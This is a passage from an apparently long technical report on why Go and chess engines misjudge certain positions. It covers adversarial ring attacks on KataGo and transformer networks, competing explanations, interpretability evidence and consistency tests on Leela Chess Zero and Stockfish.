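The first sum runs over all patches j, the second over all patches m, and d is the length of the query and key lists. The weight aᵢⱼ is larger when patch i's query matches patch j's key better. If qᵢ · kⱼ / √d is 6 for one patch and 0 for the other 99, that one patch gets about 80% of the weight, whether it is next to patch i or in the opposite corner. Stones on opposite sides of a ring can therefore affect each other within one layer.

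### A Go program without convolution

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and general training method, but replaced the convolutional layers in between with a transformer. They started with 4 layers, moved to 8 and finished with 16. The final network has 29 million parameters, compared with 47 million for the 2022 KataGo network. They estimate that an efficient training run would have taken 563 V100 GPU-days. The actual run took 1,247 because the software used a slower number format than necessary.

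Earlier Go transformers had learned from games played by people or convolutional programs. This one trained only on games between transformers, so it could not have acquired the ring weakness by imitating KataGo. It also never trained on Wu's special starting positions.

Tseng and colleagues estimate the transformer's rating from games against KataGo networks. With 32,768 visits per move, the estimate is 3,863, slightly below the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. With 65,536 visits it is 3,974, which would mean winning about 64% of games against the best human at their peak. The program is therefore only slightly superhuman, if at all, and it needs a lot of search to reach that level. KataGo's December 2023 network has about the same estimated rating with 64 visits.

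A version of the transformer with 65,536 visits, split over 64 threads, played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and rose to ninth place. Strong professionals rarely play there, so Tseng and colleagues also paid two of them to play it. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional who had 90 minutes plus overtime, by 12 points.

Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, had five minutes plus overtime in each of his two games. He opened the first with the flying dagger, gained a large lead when the transformer misplayed it, and won. He agreed to avoid that opening in the second game, which the transformer won by 4 points. *Vision transformer*, a page on the attackers' website, describes that game as close, with Li often slightly ahead. Three games, two of them fast, are only a rough check on the rating.

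The loss also suggests that self-play rather than convolution caused a weakness in early KataGo networks. The transformer trained without the flying dagger positions that Wu gave KataGo, and it seems to have developed the same weakness.

### The ring attack still works

Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to the 3.5% it won against ELF OpenGo.

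Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer, raising the transformer's search in steps to 2,048 visits. The retrained adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum used in training.

The ring tends to form in the centre, on a crowded board. *Vision transformer* describes one game in which the adversary takes the centre at move 17 and has a group there by move 49. The transformer surrounds this group, completing its ring at move 248. At move 255 it captures the stones inside, which is how a person would normally defend. But the adversary plays back into the empty space and builds a second group there. From move 283 the transformer can no longer save its ring, and it loses the ring at move 335.

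Pelrine beat the KGS version of the transformer by hand, and Tseng and colleagues report that this was the easiest of their attacks to copy. He had the inside group in place by move 56. He then gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so the transformer could have escaped by capturing one of them only if it had responded to the danger early. It resigned at move 244.

The retrained adversary also did very well against the 10-block convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained as a control, although it had never trained against that network. Its attack therefore did not rely on anything specific to transformers.

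The transformer did have a small advantage. The convolutional control became vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary while still fairly weak, whereas the transformer became vulnerable at a higher playing strength. Attention might help slightly, but the original adversary had learned its attack against convolutional networks, so the control may just have played more like the opponents the adversary had trained against.

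### Rings on a small board

The transformer was also highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board. This is evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring on a full-sized board, because the transformer should then do much better on a small board, where the whole position is easier to analyse. The 2022 KataGo network is vulnerable on boards down to 12×12, so the transformer has no clear advantage over it on small boards.

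Tseng and colleagues also built an 11×11 position by hand, with a closed ring on the board, in which Black is winning. Over ten trials at 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they moved one stone to open the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%, which is about right. Little else in the position changed, so the closed ring must have caused the error.

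More search corrected this mistake. At 2,048 visits, the transformer put White's chance in the original position at 6.5%. This is also only one position, chosen because the network gets it wrong. Still, distance across the board is very unlikely to be the problem, because an 11×11 board is just 36 patches and each of the 16 layers connects all of them.

### What the transformer result leaves open

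*Vision transformer* concludes that the experiment rules out convolution as the root cause of the weakness. A program can clearly have the weakness without convolution, but one transformer losing to a retrained adversary doesn't rule out that convolution makes the weakness worse or harder to train away.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, though they acknowledge that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

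Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem, although the small-board results make them doubt that a few more layers would help. Training may matter more than depth. The transformer had about 2.6% as much training as the 2022 KataGo network, and it had not yet become as strong as its design allows. They trained another 16-layer transformer on games by KataGo's stronger networks, and it was an estimated 277 Elo points better at 300 visits, but they did not report attacking it.

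The adversary started out already able to attack rings, so its success shows that the transformer misjudges them, but not that they are the transformer's worst weakness. An adversary trained from scratch might have found an easier attack.

### Mixing convolution and attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) combines the two designs in a network called ResTNet. Convolutional blocks handle local fights, and transformer blocks placed between them connect distant parts of the board. ResTNet treats every point as its own patch, so it doesn't merge neighbouring stones.

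Ju and colleagues first compared six-block networks on 9×9 Go. Each played the same KataGo networks, with two seconds per move for each program. The purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games, and the pure transformer won 39.9%. The best mixture, with a transformer block after every two convolutional blocks, won 60.8%. A mixture that began with a transformer block won only 43.9%, perhaps because a network has to recognize local shapes before it can usefully relate them.

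Ju and colleagues trained two networks for 19×19 Go, one with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks and the other with ten convolutional blocks. To reduce the computation needed, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of on self-play. The attackers' website had 24 games in which the original cyclic adversary got KataGo to build a ring. Ju and colleagues took positions from these games with the ring already on the board and had each network play the adversary 30 times from each position, for 720 games per network.

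| Test | Convolution only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the original cyclic adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Error in predicting who will own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The error is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the true result, where 1 means that Black ends up with a point and −1 that White does. Always predicting 0 would score 1, so ResTNet's 1.07 is no better than that. Predicting the wrong result with full confidence every time would score 4, so 1.07 could also mean that ResTNet's predictions were confidently right for most rings and confidently wrong for roughly a quarter of them, which would fit its 23.9% loss rate.

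The ladder result supports the idea that attention helps with long-range patterns in general. Ju and colleagues froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the chased stones would escape. This output could use only information the network had already computed, and ResTNet had computed much more information relevant to the prediction.

The drop from 70% to 24% is large, and this test isolates the network's judgement of rings better than full games do, since the adversary doesn't have to lure the network into building one. But the 720 games come from only 24 positions, so the result is less certain than it would be with 720 independent games. The test also used only one network of each kind.

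Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet, and they leave other adversarial strategies to future work. Tseng and colleagues' pure transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, but it lost 78% to the retrained one, even when the transformer used far more search. ResTNet already loses almost a quarter of its games to an adversary trained against a different program, though from much more dangerous starting positions. ResTNet is probably better at judging rings than a convolutional network trained on the same games, but this is no reason to think it would withstand a new attack.

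### KataGo's own transformers

The KataGo project released its first official version with transformers on 29 July 2026, and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Shin Jin-seo's match had ended eight days before, so he presumably faced a convolutional network. On 25 August the project announced that self-play would soon switch to transformers too, and a transformer has since become KataGo's highest-rated network. According to an update on 15 September, training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

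The announcement doesn't quantify the improvement. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, switched its servers to the strongest transformer within about a week. It promised customers significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but published no measurements.

In the earlier experiment, Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same computation. KataGo's experience suggests that this was due to the particular design or training of that transformer, and that transformers suit Go well. A better transformer might also judge rings better than theirs did.

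Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks on ring positions, or an attack by an adversary trained against them. KataGo's ratings can't substitute for these tests, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. Good results against the known attacks would also be weak evidence that attention helps, because KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022 and the new transformers have probably learned from them. To isolate the effect of attention, someone would have to train new adversaries against one of these transformers and against a convolutional network that had learned from the same games.

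## Why Go networks misjudge groups that form a ring

Convolutional networks and a transformer both misjudge rings, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Wu and the researchers who attacked KataGo have suggested four main explanations. The network may count the same liberties several times as it adds them up around the ring. It may use a test for eyes that works on ordinary groups but fails on rings. Its training games may have included too few rings. Or it may not have learned the danger because it played only against copies of itself, which had the same blind spot. Several of these explanations could be true at once, though they lead to different predictions.

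### Counting the same liberties repeatedly

According to Wang and colleagues, Wu hypothesizes that KataGo's network adds up a group's liberties by passing counts from stone to stone, but cannot detect when the count has come back to a point it already covered.

In an invented example, a group has four sections in a row, A, B, C and D, each with one liberty of its own, so the correct total is four. In every round, each section sends each neighbour its own liberty plus any number it received from the other side in the previous round. A section's estimate is its own liberty plus the latest numbers from both sides. The second case uses the same rule but joins D to A, so that the row becomes a ring.

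| Rounds | A's estimate in the open row | A's estimate in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 4 | 17 |

In the open row, the count stops at four because the end sections have nothing more to pass on, but in the ring it keeps growing. In a capturing race against a group with six liberties, the ring loses because it has only four, but after eight rounds the network's estimate is 17, which would mean the ring wins. The blocks of the 2022 KataGo network contain 80 convolutional layers, enough for a count to travel around a ring of 30 stones more than twice.

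The sections could avoid the error by passing on lists of names instead of numbers. A would receive "B, C, D" from one side and "D, C, B" from the other, cross out the repeats and count four. But this takes far more memory. A running total needs about one channel per direction, while a list of the points already counted needs a yes or no for up to 361 points, at every point on the board. The 2022 network has 256 channels for everything it calculates. It could compress the list, but the correct rule would still be harder to learn than the simple one, and the two give the same answer for any group that doesn't loop back on itself. (Tiny rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should be no problem. They are extremely common, and a few layers can take in the whole shape.)

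If Wu is right, breaking the ring should remove the error. He tested this by editing positions so that the surrounding group no longer connected back to itself but still shut in the stones inside, and the network usually judged the edited positions correctly.

One objection is that KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has interior liberties, so a failure to count liberties can't fully explain the mistake. Wu replied that this supports his hypothesis, because interior liberties cause no trouble without a large ring. When there is a large ring, the error appears whether most of the liberties are outside it or shared with the stones inside it. This is good evidence that the ring triggers the mistake, but weaker evidence of double counting, because other faulty rules could also fail only on rings. In early 2023 Wu was more than 70% confident that his account was roughly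 right.

The most literal version of this explanation, that the network miscounts liberties, has a problem. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary code counts some liberties and gives KataGo's network the result as an input. According to Wu's 2019 paper, this input marks stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network has to work out only larger numbers itself. Yet midway through its training, the original cyclic adversary was beating KataGo by getting it to fill one of a huge group's last two liberties. The network had the exact count and still misjudged the danger, and most of those groups weren't rings.

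Wu suspects that the network tracks what he calls fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. If a group has two liberties but the opponent must make a preparatory move before filling one of them, it has three fighting liberties. KataGo's inputs don't include this number, and the network could still pass a rough estimate of it around a ring repeatedly.

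The network could also be double-counting eyes, and Wu thinks researchers should look there first. If it counts part of an eye several times, the group will seem to have two eyes. Groups with two eyes are almost always alive in the training data, whatever surrounds them, whereas a group with many liberties can still lose a race. Double-counted eyes would therefore explain better than double-counted liberties why KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% while its ring is dying.

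Incomplete rings are harder to interpret. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team found that KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing. A count that passes only between touching stones should stop at the gap. But Go players treat two stones as connected if the opponent can't separate them, and a strong network probably does too, so the count may cross the gap.

The transformer result also rules out any version of the explanation that depends on 3×3 windows. A transformer could still learn to add up counts from patch to patch, because nothing forces it to use attention in a better way.

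### The two-headed dragon

In a podcast interview that Go Magic published as an article, Wu describes another rule that fails on rings. To tell whether a one-point eye is real, players look at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the stones around it don't all connect to each other.

In the two-headed dragon, a ring has two eyes that look false and lives anyway. In this constructed example X is Black, O is White, and the white stones outside are safe:

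```
O O O O O O O O O O O
O O X X X X X X X O O
O O X O O O O O X O O
O X X O . O . O X X O
O X a X O O O X b X O
O O X X X X X X X O O
O O O O O O O O O O O
```

Black's only eyes are a and b. White holds two of the four points diagonal to each, one inside the ring and one outside, so both eyes look false. Black's stones form two separate groups, an arc over the top and a shorter one along the bottom, but each arc has liberties at both a and b. If White plays at a, the new stone has no liberties and captures nothing, because both arcs still have b. The same is true at b, where both arcs would still have a, so White can't capture either arc.

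If the middle stone of the top row is white instead, the ring is open, and the left half of the upper arc has only one liberty, at a. White can capture it by playing there, and the rest of Black's stones die as well. Whether the two eyes are real depends on a stone several points away from both, so checking only their neighbouring points cannot determine this.

People also get this shape wrong at first, but Wu says they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. A network that relied on the diagonal points would rate a living ring as dead. The cyclic attack exploits the opposite error, in which KataGo rates a dying ring as safe, so the eye rule alone can't explain the adversary's wins. But the rule suggests that networks have more than one shortcut that fails on rings.

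Wu's first ring positions for KataGo's training covered both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues quote him as saying he spent hours adding contrasting examples, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or of "false" eyes that were actually real. Because he added both kinds of example at once, KataGo's later improvement doesn't show which error had mattered more.

### Rare rings and poor generalization

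Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason appear in less than 0.1% of normal games. Among professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and tends to make the Go news.

Training therefore does very little to correct a faulty rule. Under the loss formula in the first section, a network that gives the eventual winner a 1% chance has a value loss of −1.5 × ln 0.01, or about 6.9, on that position. If one position in 10,000 is misjudged this badly, getting them all right would lower the average loss by about 0.0007. For comparison, guessing 50% on every position gives an average loss of about 1.04.

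Adding rings to KataGo's training games helped, as it should if the network misjudges them because they are rare. Within two months of Wu's change, KataGo's predictions had shifted dramatically in many ring positions and were still improving.

But a shortage of rings in general can't be the full explanation. In each of the nine rounds of attack and defence, the victim played 18% of its games against an adversary that builds rings, yet v9 still lost to a new kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues say the networks fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even with many examples in which that feature decides the game.

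Wu argues that networks misjudge these groups because each kind of ring fight is rare in self-play. Ring fights vary in all the ways ordinary capturing races do, but the ring's stones may also connect solidly or loosely, and the group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, or contain another ring. Self-play produces enough ordinary races for the network to learn most cases, but what it learns doesn't seem to carry over to the same race with a ring. The gift attack probably has a similar cause, since it depends on a shape that is nearly always harmless.

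This complicates the idea that one faulty counting rule causes all the errors. If training on some rings had replaced that rule with a correct one, the network should have improved on every ring at once. Training may instead have left the rule in place and added exceptions for the shapes in the training data. Or there may never have been a single rule, only many rough ones that give the same answer on normal groups. The two possibilities would be hard to tell apart from the network's play alone.

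### Playing only copies of itself

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, although they acknowledge that the weakness may come from deep learning more generally. In self-play, the opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so the program is under little pressure to explore and could settle on a faulty method of judging groups.

This could plausibly happen even when rings do occur. Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture, but both copies of the network rate it as safe. White doesn't attack it, Black doesn't defend it, and the game ends with the ring still on the board. The network then learns from this game that the ring was safe. More games like this would make the error worse, however common rings were.

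Wu's seeded games count against this explanation. Those games are also self-play, yet training on them corrected most of the known errors, so search apparently finds the capture often enough once a ring is on the board. Training v9 against opponents that do attack rings didn't solve the problem.

The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games had never played itself, but it also misjudged rings. Its average squared error in predicting who would own a ring was 2.58 ± 0.59, so it was usually wrong, not just unsure. On a scale from −1 to 1, an error of about 1.6 (the square root of 2.58) means giving the ring to the wrong player with a score of about 0.6.

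So the mistake can occur without self-play. This network was much weaker than KataGo and the test used only 24 games, but ordinary weakness would more likely have produced errors in both directions. Strong human players seldom build large rings, so their games contain few examples, as KataGo's do. Self-play seems to matter mainly because it produces so few rings, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effect of rarity.

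However, the same researchers' mixed network learned from the same games and had a much smaller error, so a network's design can evidently make the right rule easier to learn. No design tested so far removes the problem.

### Looking inside KataGo's network

All of this evidence comes from the network's outputs. Wang and colleagues also compared its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce those outputs. Each layer they examined has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

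The researchers gave the network pairs of nearly identical positions, without search. In three of the pairs, a small change opens or closes a ring but leaves the best moves, the life or death of every group and the score (to within a point) unchanged. The 2022 network's activations differed clearly between paired positions at layer 26 of about 42, in two channels that the researchers label M4 and K15.

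| Pair of positions | Change | State of the ring | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | Two adjacent stones change colour | Dying | Strong, across the whole board |
| From a human's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dying | Strong, across the whole board |
| Based on the adversary's game | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Visible but fainter |
| Control, from the same game | The latest move changes place | Already open in both | Nothing unusual |

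They then gave one of these positions to nine successive versions of the 40-block network. The last two had trained on Wu's ring positions and differed from the 2022 network far more than the other six did. The differences were small up to about layer 11, became pronounced around layer 16 and grew sharply from layer 21. At layer 26, M4 and K15 stood out again. Training on rings had changed the same channels as opening the ring did, and in a similar way.

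Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root cause of the mistake, because the versions already differ in earlier layers. A simpler interpretation is that these channels represent which side is winning. KataGo evaluates an open and a closed ring very differently, so any such channel would differ between the two positions. It would change over the whole board, as M4 and K15 do, whereas a count of one group's liberties should change mainly near that group. It would also change after training on rings, because that training corrects the evaluation, and it would stay the same in the control pair. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a pair in which the evaluation changes just as much without any ring, and none of their four pairs does that.

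More generally, finding that activations vary with a feature doesn't show that the network uses them to make its decision. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) makes the same point about probing, in which researchers train a small model to read a feature from the activations. The same limit applies to the maps that Ju and colleagues drew of their mixed network's attention. In one map, a point attended only to the white stones that would survive to the end of the game, wherever they were on the board. This is one selected example, and the map doesn't show whether the network's evaluation depended on that attention.

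A causal test would change the activations and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, researchers run a network on one position, save some of its activations, and insert them while it evaluates another. One could copy M4 and K15 from the open ring into the closed one. If the evaluation didn't change, the network wouldn't be relying on those channels. If the evaluation became correct, those channels would carry the error. The error could arise in an earlier layer, though, and one would have to repeat the test layer by layer to find where.

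Nobody appears to have published such a test for rings, although the methods are now common in chess research. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used patching to study how a chess network represents future moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) broke down Leela Chess Zero's calculations into interpretable features and changed those features to check their role. The closest work in Go is *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero that mentions a group's liberty count as an example of a general concept a Go network should have, but investigates ladders.

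### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Patching could test the double-counting explanation. Researchers would first find the channels that carry a count along ordinary groups, then block those channels between two neighbouring stones of a ring while leaving the stones in place. If the count circulates around the ring, a single block should stop it, and the network should rate the ring about as it rates an open one. If the network instead has separate rules for different shapes, the same block should help with some rings but not others. The test would be difficult because KataGo's whole-board layers give information other routes around the block.

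Separating the effect of rarity from that of self-play would require training several networks from scratch, each with the same share of games starting from ring positions. Some would train on only a few kinds of ring and others on hundreds, and all would be tested on kinds that none had trained on. For each mixture, one network would play the positions out against a copy of itself and another against an opponent trained to attack rings. If rarity is the main cause, the networks trained on more kinds should do better on the new ones, whoever their opponent was. If the shared blind spot matters in its own right, the choice of opponent should affect the results even when the starting positions are the same. Using a 13×13 board would reduce the computation needed, and the 2022 KataGo network is still vulnerable at that size.

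## Set positions that chess and Go engines get wrong

Researchers can test an engine on a single position by checking its move or its estimate of who is winning. In simple enough positions, a solver can calculate the result of perfect play. In harder ones, researchers can compare the engine's answer with that of a much deeper search, although the search may share the engine's mistakes. They can also find errors without a reference answer by comparing the engine's ratings of two positions that must have the same value, for instance because one is a mirror image of the other. If the ratings are very different, at least one is wrong.

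These tests are usually much quicker than training an adversary, and they show exactly where the engine went wrong. But the researcher chooses the position, whereas an adversary has to reach it from the start of a game against an engine that is trying to win.

### Adding stones that should make no difference

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two stones inside territory that one side already controlled. They used KataGo with 800 visits per move to estimate the chance of winning. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed this estimate by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing, and the estimate for the altered position had to stay within the same margin of the estimate for the original.

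The attack succeeded if the program handled the original position correctly but, in the altered one, either misjudged the chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points or chose a move that reduced it by at least 50. The table shows how often attacks on KataGo succeeded in 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| KataGo's visits | Games with a wrong evaluation | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
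| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These are the shares of games with at least one failure among their altered positions, which averaged about 600,000 per game. Fifty visits of search is also well below the 128 or so at which KataGo becomes superhuman.

Three amateurs checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognized all of the program's new moves as mistakes when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had searched. Search therefore made mistakes rarer and the remaining ones harder for people to see.

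Stronger programs were only partly more robust. Lan and colleagues also tested four programs without search, using a stricter threshold of 70 points. KataGo, by far the strongest, chose a losing move in 82% of games, while the others did so in 88% to 93%. But KataGo's evaluation went wrong in 94% of games, compared with 84% for the much weaker Leela Zero.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the latest moves along with the board, so the added stones imply that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play such a move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

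The record of recent moves explains some of the failures. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's policy for a board with its policy for the same board after a different order of moves. This reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo's choice of move, without search, from 84% to 58%. The order of moves doesn't explain the many failures that remain. The objection shows that this is not a practical way to beat KataGo, but a person looking at the same board would still find the right move.

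Using KataGo as the judge probably hides its worst errors. With 800 visits, it usually rates a dying ring of stones as safe, so it would have missed the mistake that loses the most games.

### Endgames with an exact solution

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) avoided this problem by using an exact solver. Late in a game of Go, safe stones can divide the board into small areas that don't affect each other. The solver analyses each area separately and combines the results, which lets it solve endgames of more than 60 moves. The hardest test positions were 22 problems from a mathematics book. In each, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver also played out some of these problems perfectly, which produced 126 more positions, most of them easier.

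The table gives the share of positions where KataGo chose a move that keeps the best result. The small network has 6 blocks of 96 channels, and the large one has 18 blocks of 384 channels.

| Positions | Small network, no search | Small, 100 visits | Large network, no search | Large, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40% | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| 126 from perfect play | 78% | 84% | 94% | 98% |

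The large network did much better than the small one and gained more from search on the hard problems. The small network reached only about 60% accuracy on these, even with 102,400 visits. The large network's accuracy rose at first as the search grew and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move with a moderate search but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. In another, it never gave any move, including the winning one, more than a 40% chance of winning.

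Husna and Müller then played KataGo, with the large network and 500 visits, against the solver. Starting from the positions taken from perfect play, KataGo kept its win 90.8% of the time. That is lower than its 98% on single moves, presumably because one mistake anywhere in the rest of the game is enough to lose.

Most of these errors are tiny. KataGo often takes a simple capture that is worth slightly less than the best move, and it loses only because the problems leave no margin for error. An amateur couldn't use such errors to win from an empty board, but they show that KataGo is some way from perfect play even in the simplest phase of the game. Husna and Müller cite a similar surprise in Awari, a close relative of Oware. After researchers solved the game, they found that two top programs thought to be almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

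### A problem from 1713

Igo Hatsuyōron is a Japanese collection of very hard Go problems from 1713. Many players consider Problem 120 the hardest ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the best result for both sides. The solution involves huge groups racing to capture each other, and an early choice can decide a fight a hundred moves later. Players have spent years on the problem and published books about it without settling the answer.

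The trading firm Jane Street, which ran the KataGo project at the time, says on its blog that KataGo and every earlier program missed many of the problem's key moves. The KataGo project then trained a network on this one problem for a week. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or from variations that people had analysed, and the rest were ordinary games. KataGo received only the positions, not the moves that people thought best.

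By the end of the week, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, including the strangest one, which it found only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, while KataGo's had White winning by one or two. No solver can check a problem this large, but early human analysis supported the new moves. KataGo still misjudged some variations badly and sometimes needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

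So the network could learn these shapes but had not learned them from ordinary self-play. But training it on this one problem took a week on 28 GPUs, or 196 GPU-days, more than a third of what KataGo's entire original run took. Jane Street's post leaves open whether there is a way to make a program good at composed problems in general with less compute.

### Chess positions that should have the same value

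The chess counterpart of Leela Zero is Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source engine built like AlphaZero. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested it on hundreds of thousands of positions, mostly from games between strong players. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and each of these four changes should leave the rating almost the same:

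- rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns, since only pawns have a direction (castling must also be impossible)
- playing the move that Leela itself recommends
- playing a move when it is the only legal one
- giving White's position to Black and Black's to White.

| Change | Rating differs by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 0.2% | 0.03% |
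| Only legal move | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping sides | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela examined 400 positions, or nodes, in each search, which is enough for superhuman play. In one position from a master-level game, it recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate dropped to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

More search helped a lot. Without any search, Leela's rating of the position changed by more than 0.25 after its own recommended move in 11.2% of positions. That fell to 0.5% with 100 nodes, 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200. From 400 to 3,200 nodes, the number of large errors fell almost in proportion to the extra search. By contrast, KataGo still lost most of its games to the original cyclic adversary after a far larger increase in search.

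The comparison favors Leela because Fluri and colleagues counted errors in positions that nobody had picked to cause them. They also ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixed and mutated the worst positions it found. At 1,600 nodes per search, differences exceeded 0.5 in 0.05% of cases with randomly sampled boards without pawns, and in 0.2% to 0.5% with the genetic algorithm.

Stockfish, the other leading chess engine, also failed all four checks, although its ratings are on a different scale and can't be compared directly. These tests miss any mistake that an engine makes consistently. For example, if KataGo rates a dying ring as safe in all eight orientations of the board, a symmetry test won't detect the error.

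### Plaskett's puzzle and two ways of searching

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides choose their best moves and skips moves that can't affect the result. Suppose it has found a move that keeps White a pawn ahead. While examining a second move, it finds a reply that wins a knight for Black. White would never choose the second move, so the search can ignore Black's other replies to it. Stockfish also examines unpromising moves less deeply at first, but it returns to them as the search continues.

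Leela's tree search mostly explores the moves that its network rates highly. Leela evaluates each position much better than Stockfish but far more slowly. In a 2021 tournament, Stockfish examined about 150 million positions per second and Leela about 140,000.

Plaskett's puzzle, a famous chess problem, shows how this can go wrong. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and it is named after the grandmaster James Plaskett, who showed it to players at a tournament in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White, already behind in material, has to give up a knight early on and gets nothing back until checkmate about a dozen moves later.

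In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave both engines a corrected version of the position. Stockfish 14 at first rated White as losing, but found the forced mate after 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela still rated White as losing after examining 60 million nodes, which by the tournament's standard is equivalent to 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish used. It spent 92.5% of its search on one wrong first move and 7.4% on the right one. Its network had given these moves prior probabilities of 15.8% and 7.4%.

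Maharaj and colleagues played the right first move for Leela, which then found the mate after searching 5.5 million nodes. Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. In the full puzzle, Leela had already spent about 4.4 million nodes on that move. If it had kept spending the same share of its search there, it would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million nodes in total, so it may have come fairly close to solving the puzzle.

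### A counting game on a chessboard

In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd. If a single heap is hidden, a player can't tell who is winning, however many others are visible. In chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is winning. Neural networks are hard to train on functions in which changing any one detail can reverse the answer, and *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) found that AlphaZero-style programs stopped learning Nim properly before the number of heaps reached ten.

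Zhou and Riis also constructed a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. On one side of the board, whoever has to move first loses, so the result depends on who runs out of spare pawn moves on the other side. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a prior of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But the search found the winning move after three nodes, so this error would hardly matter in practice.

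Zhou and Riis also give a more serious example that doesn't involve counting. In a position from a real game between Stockfish 12 and Leela, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela didn't find it after searching more than a million nodes. The first move had a prior of 16.5%, high enough for the search to examine it many times, so the search presumably neglected a later move in the sequence. They write that an alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

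### Fortresses and Penrose's position

A fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold forever because the stronger side has no way in. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed this one, with White to move, as a puzzle that people understand and computers don't. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (k for king, q for queen, r for rook, b for bishop, p for pawn):

```
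8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and pawns. But the bishops are the only black pieces that can move. All three are on dark squares, which they can never leave, and all of White's pieces are on light squares. As long as White keeps moving the king between light squares, Black can't give check or capture anything, and the game is a draw. White's only other legal moves are pawn moves, such as capturing a rook, and these lose because they free Black's trapped pieces.

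A search has trouble detecting the draw because Black still has a huge material advantage however far ahead the search looks. The rule that ends a game after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move only applies a hundred turns later. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) found in *Diversifying AI* that an online version of Stockfish correctly rated the position as a draw with one black bishop but not with two, although the second bishop is just as useless as the first.

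Zahavy and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, collected 53 such positions, which they call the Penrose set. A small version of AlphaZero evaluated only 4% of them correctly. (The paper also gives 41% for what looks like the same setup, perhaps because that figure allows a larger error.) When half of its self-play games started from these positions and other puzzles, AlphaZero got 96% right.

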